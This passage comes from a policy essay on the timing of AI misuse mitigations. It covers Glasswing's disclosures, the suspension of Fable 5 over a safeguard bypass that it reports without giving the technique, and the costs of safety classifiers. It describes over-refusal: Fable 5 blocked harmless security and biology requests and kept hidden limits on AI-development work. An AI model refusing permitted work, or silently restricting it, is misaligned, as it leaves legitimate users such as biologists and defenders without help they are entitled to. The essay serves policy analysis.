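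Mitigations in the lower part of the table have to begin before the first dangerous model exists, while models still look harmless. A defence that takes two years to put in place has to be started 17 to 20 months before that model arrives, even with a buffer of four to seven months. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, models will be at 5–8% of the dangerous level when the work has to start, compared with about 3% if there were no buffer.

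### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic deliberately created a buffer by giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software instead of releasing it, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The 12 launch partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft (Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026)), and about 40 more organisations soon joined. About 150 others followed in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many of them in power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely covered.

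The companies that control their own software gained the most. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser before releasing it, and most users receive such updates automatically. Within about six weeks, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious, though Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed in total.

The open-source record is much weaker. Two versions of Anthropic's public dashboard can be compared, one from 22 May, quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and one from 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

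| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws almost tripled because reports arrived far faster than fixes. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fix their own code much faster. For example, customers using a weaker Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

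How many of these fixes came in time depends on what counts as a similar model. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on AISI's tests in the same month, so Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor lasted only weeks. Maintainers had patched fewer than 100 of the open-source flaws by late May. But GPT-5.5 had its developer's safeguards. Open-weight models took longer to catch up, and Kimi K3 still fell well short in July. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months.

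Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list, about 4% of the 5,276 flaws he counted as real and distinct. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 claimed discoveries, which puts the share below 1%. But that total appears to consist of what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, meaning every suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The dashboard counts 629 fixes, or 12% of reported flaws. Anthropic says it probably misses some fixes that maintainers make quietly, so the true share may be higher, though hardly high enough to call the backlog under control.

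Garrity's complaint about the quality of the reports is also serious. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. More than 90% of the reports in the sample that Anthropic and outside firms had checked by May were real. Anthropic has since sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving these volunteers to do the checking instead of the company.

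Keeping flaws secret while people fix them also works less well than it used to. Details of two serious flaws, in PHP and Java, leaked before their planned publication in late 2026, Hackaday reports. The developers of OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote machines, said that AI had several times found a bug that another researcher then found independently (Hackaday). An attacker could also find such a bug before it is fixed. The software industry's usual 90 days between discovery and disclosure may therefore be too long, even though many maintainers can't work any faster.

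Glasswing gave useful time to large companies with their own engineers and automatic updates. It helped volunteer projects much less, and it couldn't ensure that hospitals installed patches.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards. Only selected Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

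The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the finding with the Treasury secretary on 11 June. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A formal letter followed that afternoon.

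The government's case comes mainly from unnamed officials in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). They said at least five other companies had also called, that officials had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and that the company was overconfident. One official said models at the Mythos level should go through the government first so that it could harden its own security systems. This is an argument for an adaptation buffer, though it came three days after the release. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

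Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It also said that the technique worked only in narrow circumstances and had exposed a few minor flaws, and that withdrawing models on such grounds would stop nearly every release in the industry. Anthropic later found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was shown the report by the company, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

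The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, but foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting. The controls had deprived defenders of a tool meant to give them a head start. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the bypass technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and began drafting a common severity scale for such bypasses with other companies.

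Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the episode shows what happens when a government has not prepared. The government had created a voluntary process for reviewing models by executive order only ten days earlier, and it had no agreed test for whether the Amazon report was alarming. Rebecca Hersman, former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes a "pickup game" in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went (Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). Others think the government acted on weak evidence. Moussouris says the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders normally ask, and a legal scholar told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

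The two readings are largely compatible. With an agreed scale of severity, officials could have asked within a day whether weaker models could do the same thing, and Anthropic's tests suggest they could. Still, preparation might not have been enough. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials who want to restrict a particular company can do so even under a carefully drafted law.

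The case partly supports the claim that delay produces hasty rules. The government acted hastily after years in which Congress had passed no law on the subject. But the action was a single order, which the government reversed in less than three weeks. Anthropic's 2024 warning was about panicked legislation, which would have been much harder to undo.

### What can be undone

Most damage from cyber attacks can be repaired to some degree. A hospital can restore its files from backups, and a bank can replace stolen cards. One patch can protect every machine that installs it, including those attackers haven't reached yet, so a late defence still helps. But recovery may take a long time if many organisations need help at once. According to NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, the journalist Nicole Perlroth wrote in November 2026 that she was hearing of six-month waits for the firms that clean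 up after breaches, though this is hearsay.

Other cyber harms are permanent. Stolen medical records and state secrets can't be made secret again, and patients can die because a hospital's systems are down. A long attack on a power grid could kill many people.

The worst harm from a biological attack is mostly permanent, and it can keep growing without further action by the attacker. Police who arrest a hacker usually stop that hacker's attacks, but arresting someone who has released a contagious virus does not stop the virus. A vaccine that arrives eleven months later cannot help people who have already died. A government can distribute masks and detect cases early only if it has already bought the masks and built the laboratories.

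The release of an open-weight model can't be undone, and its effects may last longer in biology than in cybersecurity. A model becomes less useful to hackers as people fix the flaws it can find, at least against organisations that install the patches. Instructions for growing a known pathogen remain dangerous, because people have to be vaccinated against it one at a time.

Defenders who act late also have more chances to learn in cyber operations than in biology. Cyber defenders see attacks every day, most of them small, and can change their priorities before a very large one. Biological attacks are so rare that the first clear evidence of AI's help could be a catastrophe. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because a few weeks may have been all the defenders needed. A biological equivalent would arrive while the United States still doesn't require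 companies that sell DNA to check what they ship.

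## What acting too early costs

If attackers never get the help that the forecasts describe, every precaution against it will still have caused some loss. A few of these losses are easy to measure, such as the computing power that safety classifiers use. Most are not, because nobody can count the experiments that biologists gave up or the companies that never started. People therefore tend to give them less weight than an epidemic or a blackout, which are easy to picture.

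### Rules that miss the danger

Amodei's estimate that requirements of little value can take up 95% of compliance work comes from Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy it adopted in 2023. The estimate is an impression, and Amodei gives no figures for staff time or money. Amodei calls such waste "a very likely outcome" of any fixed list of requirements for future models. Two years earlier, Anthropic (2024) had told California legislators that the same policy was a reasonable burden for any company able to train the most expensive models. Both statements can be true, since a company may be able to handle the work even if most of it is wasted. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy when it finds such waste, but a company that finds it in a law has to wait for legislators to change the law.

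California came close to passing such a law in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan and test whether the models could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. An early version would also have created a state agency for frontier models and let the state sue for large penalties before any harm occurred.

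Anthropic opposed that version. It argued that best practices were still a matter of research, so the state might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own policy, yet found it full of ambiguities when first applying it to a product. It proposed that companies write their own plans and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

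Legislators then dropped the new agency and narrowed the state's power to act before harm. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", although it wasn't certain. The evidence about AI had hardly changed in the month since its first letter, so the bill's expected downsides had shrunk because of the redrafting rather than the delay.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, still called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether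 or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted rules based on an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had criticized it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener said that leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill, and that without it developers faced only voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, answered the point about risky settings by arguing that if a developer builds a system unsafely, nobody can enforce rules about what people then do with it.

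Later events partly support both sides. The strongest cyber capabilities appeared first in models from large developers, which the bill targeted. But open-weight models matched some of those capabilities within months, and a rule for the most expensive models may not cover the cheaper ones that catch up. Nobody knows whether the required safety plans would have prevented any harm, since the leading developers already had similar ones. For those companies, the bill might have added little burden and little benefit.

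After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts and later signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener's office says it turns developers' voluntary commitments into law. The veto delayed legislation by about a year, and Anthropic supported the resulting law without reservations about its timing.

### Refusals that hinder legitimate users

Safety classifiers are the one early mitigation with published data on its drawbacks. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", introduced in 2025, cut the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in Anthropic's original test, but the system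 was expensive enough to limit its use.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. A simple program called a probe first reads the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway, and flags suspicious exchanges. Only those go to a classifier that uses more computation and examines the question and answer together. The new system adds about 1% to the model's computation and refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic. During more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a single technique that got detailed answers to all the forbidden questions.

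All the researchers work at Anthropic, so an outside check would be useful. If the figures are right, waiting a year would have made this protection more than twenty times cheaper. But the researchers learned how to make it cheaper partly by studying attacks on the first version, so some of the saving depended on having built that version.

A low average rate of mistaken refusals can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose 1% of requests concern biology and all the mistaken refusals fall on them. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that 5% of biology requests are mistakenly refused, and the earlier overall rate of 0.38% would mean that 38% are.

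The 0.05% figure also comes from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic chose much broader filters for Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model at launch. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while researchers refined the filters. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had reduced these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. The company had therefore decided that it could safely allow about six in seven of the requests it had been diverting.

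Professional biologists gained least from the update. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so drug developers can't use it for much of their work. Much of that work looks dangerous to outsiders. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying a snake venom. The people who lose access therefore include some who would build defences against a biological attack. They can still use a capable model, which limits their loss, but nobody has measured how much research the restriction delays.

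Network defenders have the same problem, because searching your own software for flaws looks much like searching someone else's. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than for any earlier model. The day after the release, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Fable 5 was refusing customers' harmless questions, and that earlier releases had already annoyed security researchers in the same way.

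Some users pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for certain blocked requests, including those its biology classifiers stop before the model has answered. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and says the categories it charges for have the fewest false alarms.

Fable 5 also had hidden limits on helping people develop other advanced models. After open-source researchers and some AI safety experts objected, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. A hidden safeguard is worse for legitimate users than an open refusal, because they can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or has been restricted.

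### GPT-2 and the cost of a false alarm

If a warning predicts harm that doesn't occur, people may be less willing to believe the next one. The usual example in AI is GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. The company released a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

By then, researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already available. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, though OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two recent computer science graduates had built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing. The delay gave society about six months before someone else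 could release an equivalent. During that time, outside researchers couldn't test the full model, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

Critics of AI companies still bring up GPT-2 when a developer withholds a model, but no study seems to have measured whether the episode made people trust later warnings less. Governments clearly kept listening. Amodei testified before the US Senate in July 2023, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. OpenAI had also called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, which probably did less damage than a confident prediction would have.

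Better evidence comes from weather forecasting. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes kill more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. These percentages don't apply to AI, because AI warnings are too infrequent for people to learn how often they are wrong, as they can with tornado warnings. But the study shows that false alarms can lead to deaths by making later warnings less credible.

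People can also lose credibility by giving the wrong reason for a precaution. Toner suspects that some advocates of strict controls worry mainly about AI systems escaping human control, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. As a result, they seem to want permanent restrictions on everyone's computers, when many of them want only a delay. Anthropic raised a similar concern about regulation when it told Newsom that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be if people associated preventing catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules".

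### Concentration of power

Unlike a start-up, a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in revenue. Frazier (2026) argues in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that safety rules with high compliance costs can therefore concentrate power, a danger Amodei himself warns about. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act try to avoid this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from some or all of their provisions. Frazier says start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them, but he gives no figures.

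Both sides of the dispute over SB 1047 claimed to be defending the public against big technology companies. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, rather than "big tech", to dominate. One of the bill's sponsors blamed the veto on the industry's money and influence. Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, so it is hard to see it as a law that large developers wanted for their own protection. The bill might still have hurt smaller companies, for instance if large developers had stopped releasing models that start-ups build on.

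Limits on open-weight models would concentrate power more directly. A developer can't screen people who run its model on their own computers, so a law that requires screening amounts to a ban on open release. Researchers would no longer be able to examine how such models work, and hospitals that may not send patient records to an outside company would lose a way to use AI. Everyone else would depend more on a few companies and on the government that regulates them. In June 2026, a single order from Washington cut off Fable 5's users around the world, which no government could do to people who had already downloaded a model. Toner warns that enforcing the limits would also mean monitoring more and more people as computing gets cheaper.

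Governments may also keep emergency powers after the reason for them has gone. For example, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which broadened the government's power to demand business records. The National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which this programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress originally set the power to expire at the end of 2005 but kept extending it, with some new limits, until it lapsed in 2020. The June suspension isn't an example of this problem, since officials lifted it after 18 days.

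Frazier recommends expiry dates for AI laws and a duty to collect data on whether they work. The history of Section 215 suggests that the data matter more than the expiry dates, because legislators can easily renew a power if nobody has to show that it is useful. Amodei wants to let governments block models only for four risks and to protect companies against political favouritism. This would reduce the danger, but officials would still decide what counts as an unacceptable risk.

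### Money and attention

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case against planning too heavily for rapid AI progress. Money and staff committed to a speculative threat are not available for known ones, and premature rules can hamper the AI tools that defenders already use. The review, which language models mostly drafted and RAND researchers directed and checked, doesn't estimate the size of these harms. It also rightly warns about a common argument for early action, that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared. Taken to extremes, this could justify almost any expense, because one more precaution always looks minor next to a catastrophe.

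Acting early against a feared smallpox attack did harm in the United States in 2003. The government planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers, followed by millions of other emergency workers. Only about 40,000 civilians were willing to have the vaccine, a few dozen of them developed suspected heart inflammation, and no attack came. Local health departments reported that the campaign had taken staff away from their other work, including preparations for other kinds of biological attack.

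A hospital with a small security budget faces a similar choice. If it buys a product marketed as able to detect AI agents, it may have to keep using an unsupported server for another year, and ordinary criminals already know how to break into such servers.

### Measures that pay off anyway

Supporters of early action reply that many precautions, such as prompt patching and disease surveillance, are worth having even if the forecasts are wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend such investments, including technical expertise in government and the capacity to test models and track trends. Testing can also show that a more burdensome precaution is unnecessary.

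They also argue that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building testing facilities too early. That is convincing for testing facilities, which are cheap. It doesn't justify governments restricting models on the same assumption, because restricting them too early would do much more harm.

Even the best of these measures have drawbacks. Rushed patches can break systems, protective masks expire, and a surveillance laboratory needs staff every year. The measures are good value only if people would use them even without AI, so a laboratory that can detect only one engineered pathogen is hardly good value.

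### The year-2000 problem

Supporters also say that successful prevention looks like overreaction, because people see the expense but not the disaster it averted. The year-2000 computer problem is the standard example. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, with unpredictable effects on banks, power stations and hospitals. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and very little went wrong when the date came.

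People who have studied Y2K still disagree about why so little went wrong. The historian Zachary Loeb argues that programmers prevented a disaster through years of work. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the repairs, agrees. The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the work was unnecessary, and that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever failed. The best evidence for his view is that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less than the United States or Britain and also had few problems. The same was true of many small businesses and schools.

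That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because countries that did less often relied less on computers, and they could use software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. Some unrepaired systems also caused harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months in 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

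Both sides are probably right about different systems. Waiting for a failure makes sense for a school's timetable but not for a medical test, where the first sign of trouble may be an injured patient. The lack of a disaster doesn't by itself show which repairs were worth the money, because pointless repairs would also have been followed by no disaster. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without the repairs.

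The year-2000 problem was also easier to judge in advance. Everyone knew the date, and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what happened. A company can similarly test its cyber defences by letting a model attack a copy of its network. There is no such test for a biological attack, so early spending on biological defences will be harder to justify afterwards, even if it works.

### What is lost if the forecast is wrong

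The table ranks measures by how much would be lost by taking them if models never acquire the dangerous capability, from least to most. The order is a rough judgement because most of these losses have no agreed monetary value.

| Measure | What is lost | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models and tracking trends | Some staff and computing time | Better evidence for every other decision |
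| Patching and replacing old systems | Money, and occasional outages | Protection against ordinary criminals |
| Disease surveillance and protective equipment | Public money, and stocks that expire | Protection against natural outbreaks |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Extra checks and delays for laboratories | Protection against attackers who don't use AI |
| Narrow classifiers on one company's model | About 1% more computing, and some harmless requests | Experience with building safeguards |
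| Transparency laws | Paperwork | Public information about models |
| Broad blocks or restricted access to a model | Research and defensive work | Flaws that selected users find and fix |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block a release | Delayed products, less competition, and possible political abuse | Independent test results |
| Lasting limits on open-weight models | Independent research, competition and privacy | Very little |

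A measure's details can change its place in the ranking. A blocking power that covers few models and expires unless its results justify renewal would move up, while a classifier as broad as Fable 5's first biology filter belongs with the blocking powers. The ranking leaves out how much harm each measure would prevent if the forecast were right. Limits on open-weight models come last, but they would be among the few measures that could stop a dangerous model from spreading so widely that it couldn't be recalled.

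Several of the measures near the top of the list take years to build, such as replacing old systems and setting up disease surveillance, so there is little reason to delay them. Some lower down can wait, such as restricting a model, which a developer can do within hours. A law that lets a government block a model's release is harder to judge. It may take years to pass, so waiting for proof could make it too late, but it would also be one of the most damaging measures on the list if it proved unnecessary.

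## Choosing a date under uncertainty

Forecasters disagree by years about when models will give attackers serious help, but a government that wants hospitals to replace their old systems has to choose a start date. It can do so without settling the disagreement, but it needs a rough probability for each forecast date and a view of how much worse it is to start a month late than a month early.

### The readiness date

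Let F(t) be the probability that some model has the dangerous capability by month t. Let e be the monthly loss of money, research or competition from having a mitigation in place before the capability arrives, and let l be the monthly harm from the capability existing without the mitigation.

Suppose the planner postpones readiness by one month. If the capability has already arrived, which has probability F(t), the postponement adds a month of lateness and costs l. Otherwise it saves e. Postponing therefore pays as long as

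e × (1 − F(t)) > l × F(t)

The best readiness date is the one at which the two sides are equal:

F(t) = e/(e + l)

Work has to start one lead time earlier. Retailers use the same formula to balance unsold newspapers against missed sales.

The fraction e/(e + l) works as a standard of proof. If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the mitigation should be ready once the chance of arrival reaches 10%. Someone who wants 95% certainty before any protection is in place is implicitly treating being a month early as 19 times as bad as being a month late.

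In an invented example, the median forecast arrival is 24 months away, with a 10% chance of arrival by month 10. The forecast is lognormal (the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve), so very late dates are more likely than under an ordinary bell curve. The mitigation has a lead time of 18 months.

| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Chance of arrival at the readiness date | Readiness date | When work should start |
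|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times | 10% | Month 10 | 8 months ago |
| Three times | 25% | Month 15 | 3 months ago |
| Equal | 50% | Month 24 | In 6 months |
| One third | 75% | Month 38 | In about 20 months |

All four planners accept the same forecast, but their start dates differ by more than two years. If a month late is nine times as bad as a month early, the best start date has already passed, but starting today is still much better than waiting. Starting today has an expected loss equivalent to being about 32 months early. Waiting another six months, so that the mitigation is ready at the median date, raises that to about 51.

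Greater uncertainty moves the best date to be ready away from the worse mistake, so it doesn't by itself justify waiting. Suppose the forecast's median stays at 24 months but its 10% point moves from month 10 to month 6. The planner for whom being late is nine times as bad as being early should now be ready four months earlier. The planner for whom being early is three times as bad as being late should be ready about a year later, around month 50.

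The dangerous capability might never arrive. If there is an even chance of that, and the original forecast holds otherwise, the first planner's readiness date moves only from month 10 to between months 13 and 14. The planner with equal costs should never build the mitigation, because the chance that the capability has arrived stays below 50% in every month. This doubt therefore matters much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones.

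### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probability of a risk from human-level AI cannot be meaningfully estimated, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Forecasts of misuse have a somewhat better basis because they can draw on test results and real attacks, but their probabilities are still largely a matter of judgement.

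Starting today is justified only if the chance of arrival within the lead time is greater than e/(e + l), where e is the harm from being ready a month early and l is the harm from being ready a month late. In the example, the chance of arrival within 18 months is about 34%, so work should start now if l is at least twice e. If the median arrival time were four years, with the same proportional spread, l would have to be about 12 times e. With a median of eight years, it would have to be about 140 times e. A ratio of 140 is conceivable for stockpiling masks, because facing a pandemic without them is so much worse than storing masks that turn out to be unnecessary. It is much harder to defend for a ban on open-weight models, because a needless ban would do far more damage than needless masks.

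Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat forecasts of rapid AI progress as scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This avoids false precision, but a government can't prepare fully for every plausible scenario. When it chooses which ones to fund, it makes a rough judgement of their probability, even if it doesn't write down a number.

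### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every month of delay does the same harm. If capability keeps doubling, the second year without protection is probably much worse than the first, which is a reason to be ready earlier. A single epidemic could also do most of the harm at once. The cost of being early also varies from month to month. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, were most expensive in their first months.

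Some mitigations also change when a danger arrives. Restricting access to a model delays the day when most attackers have its abilities, which gives slower defences more time. A mitigation can also bring the danger forward, as when a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is. Because the forecast then depends on which mitigations are used and when, a planner has to compare whole courses of action instead of choosing a date from a single forecast.

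The formula also assumes that the same party bears both e and l. In practice, a developer bears much of the cost of an early safeguard through lost sales, while other people bear most of the harm from a late one. A company that counts only its own losses, even honestly, will choose a later date than a government that counts everyone's.

Finally, the formula sets the date once, but a real planner can revise it. The planner with equal costs has six months before work must start. If nothing happens in that time, the median arrival date moves by less than two weeks, because the forecast gave only a 2% chance of arrival that soon. A new laboratory trial could move it by much more, so waiting is useful mainly when somebody is gathering evidence.

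### The value of waiting

Economists have studied how much that evidence is worth when a decision can't be undone. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve or develop land when development is irreversible. They showed that if better information is on its way, preservation has an extra value because the land can still be developed later. This holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. In a similar result the same year, Claude Henry found that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

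Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). One of their examples is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building today is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, even though the investor gives up the first year's sales.

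For AI, this supports waiting before passing a law that would be hard to repeal, provided that useful evidence will arrive soon and waiting does little harm. A long lead time makes waiting more harmful, but a government can often start the slow preparation before deciding whether to make a measure binding. If drafting a law and training inspectors takes 15 months of an 18-month lead time, the government can begin both today and decide in 15 months, with the extra evidence gathered by then, whether to bring the law into force. Until then, it risks only the salaries of the people who do this work.

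The same reasoning also supports early precautions, because harm can be irreversible. In 1996 Charles Kolstad analysed this conflict for greenhouse gases. Emissions stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut them before the science is settled. But there is also a reason to wait, because money spent on cleaner power stations can't be recovered. Kolstad noted that the permanence of emissions affects today's decision only if people might later want to remove gas from the air, since they can still emit less if that is all they want.

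Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and this matters in proportion to the chance that people will want to recall it. That chance is small for a model that can barely write an exploit and much larger for one that might guide a novice through growing a pathogen. The difficulty of repealing a law likewise matters in proportion to the chance that the law will prove mistaken.

In their 2003 review of this research, *Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich found that the prospect of learning more later can justify either more prevention today or less, depending on what is irreversible and how people value risk. Expecting to know more next year is therefore not enough on its own to justify either acting early or waiting.

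### Economic models of AI regulation

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes one of the strongest formal cases for adopting a transformative technology slowly. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the damage would grow with its capability. After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back.

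Society learns simply by waiting. If μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, each quiet year lowers the belief:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen and assumes that, if it does, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology only when its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the current probability of disaster, the arrival rate and the chance of being unable to switch back. The example assumes that half the sectors would be unable to switch back and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output.

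On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster progress makes slower adoption better because the possible damage also grows faster, and because delay loses less when so much of the benefit lies in the distant future. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

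The 40-year figure is not advice for AI, because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one. At the slower growth rate, the model's formula has no sector switching for about the first 18 years, partly because there is so little to gain. Acemoglu and Lensman say that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse. Their model has no such safeguards, so it can't show when to introduce them. Its more durable results are that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and that regulators can help by delaying the most dangerous uses until the risk looks lower.

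The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) drops that assumption. In its two-period model, wider use in the first period makes it more likely that a hidden harm is discovered before the second.

Suppose that using a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it also does damage of 3 per period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who can't learn whether the technology is harmful should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 33%. A planner who learns this from full adoption, and can then withdraw the technology, should accept a chance of up to 49%. (This figure follows from the payoffs in Gans's draft, whose printed formula has a sign error.) The second threshold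 is higher because adoption risks a loss in the first period but shows the planner whether to continue.

The table shows how the possibility of learning changes the best speed of adoption in the four cases Gans compares. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt the technology even without learning anything.

| How society learns | If adoption can be undone | If adoption can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
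| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimistic planner, faster or unchanged for a pessimistic one |
| From laboratory tests | Unchanged | Slower for an optimistic planner, unchanged for a pessimistic one |

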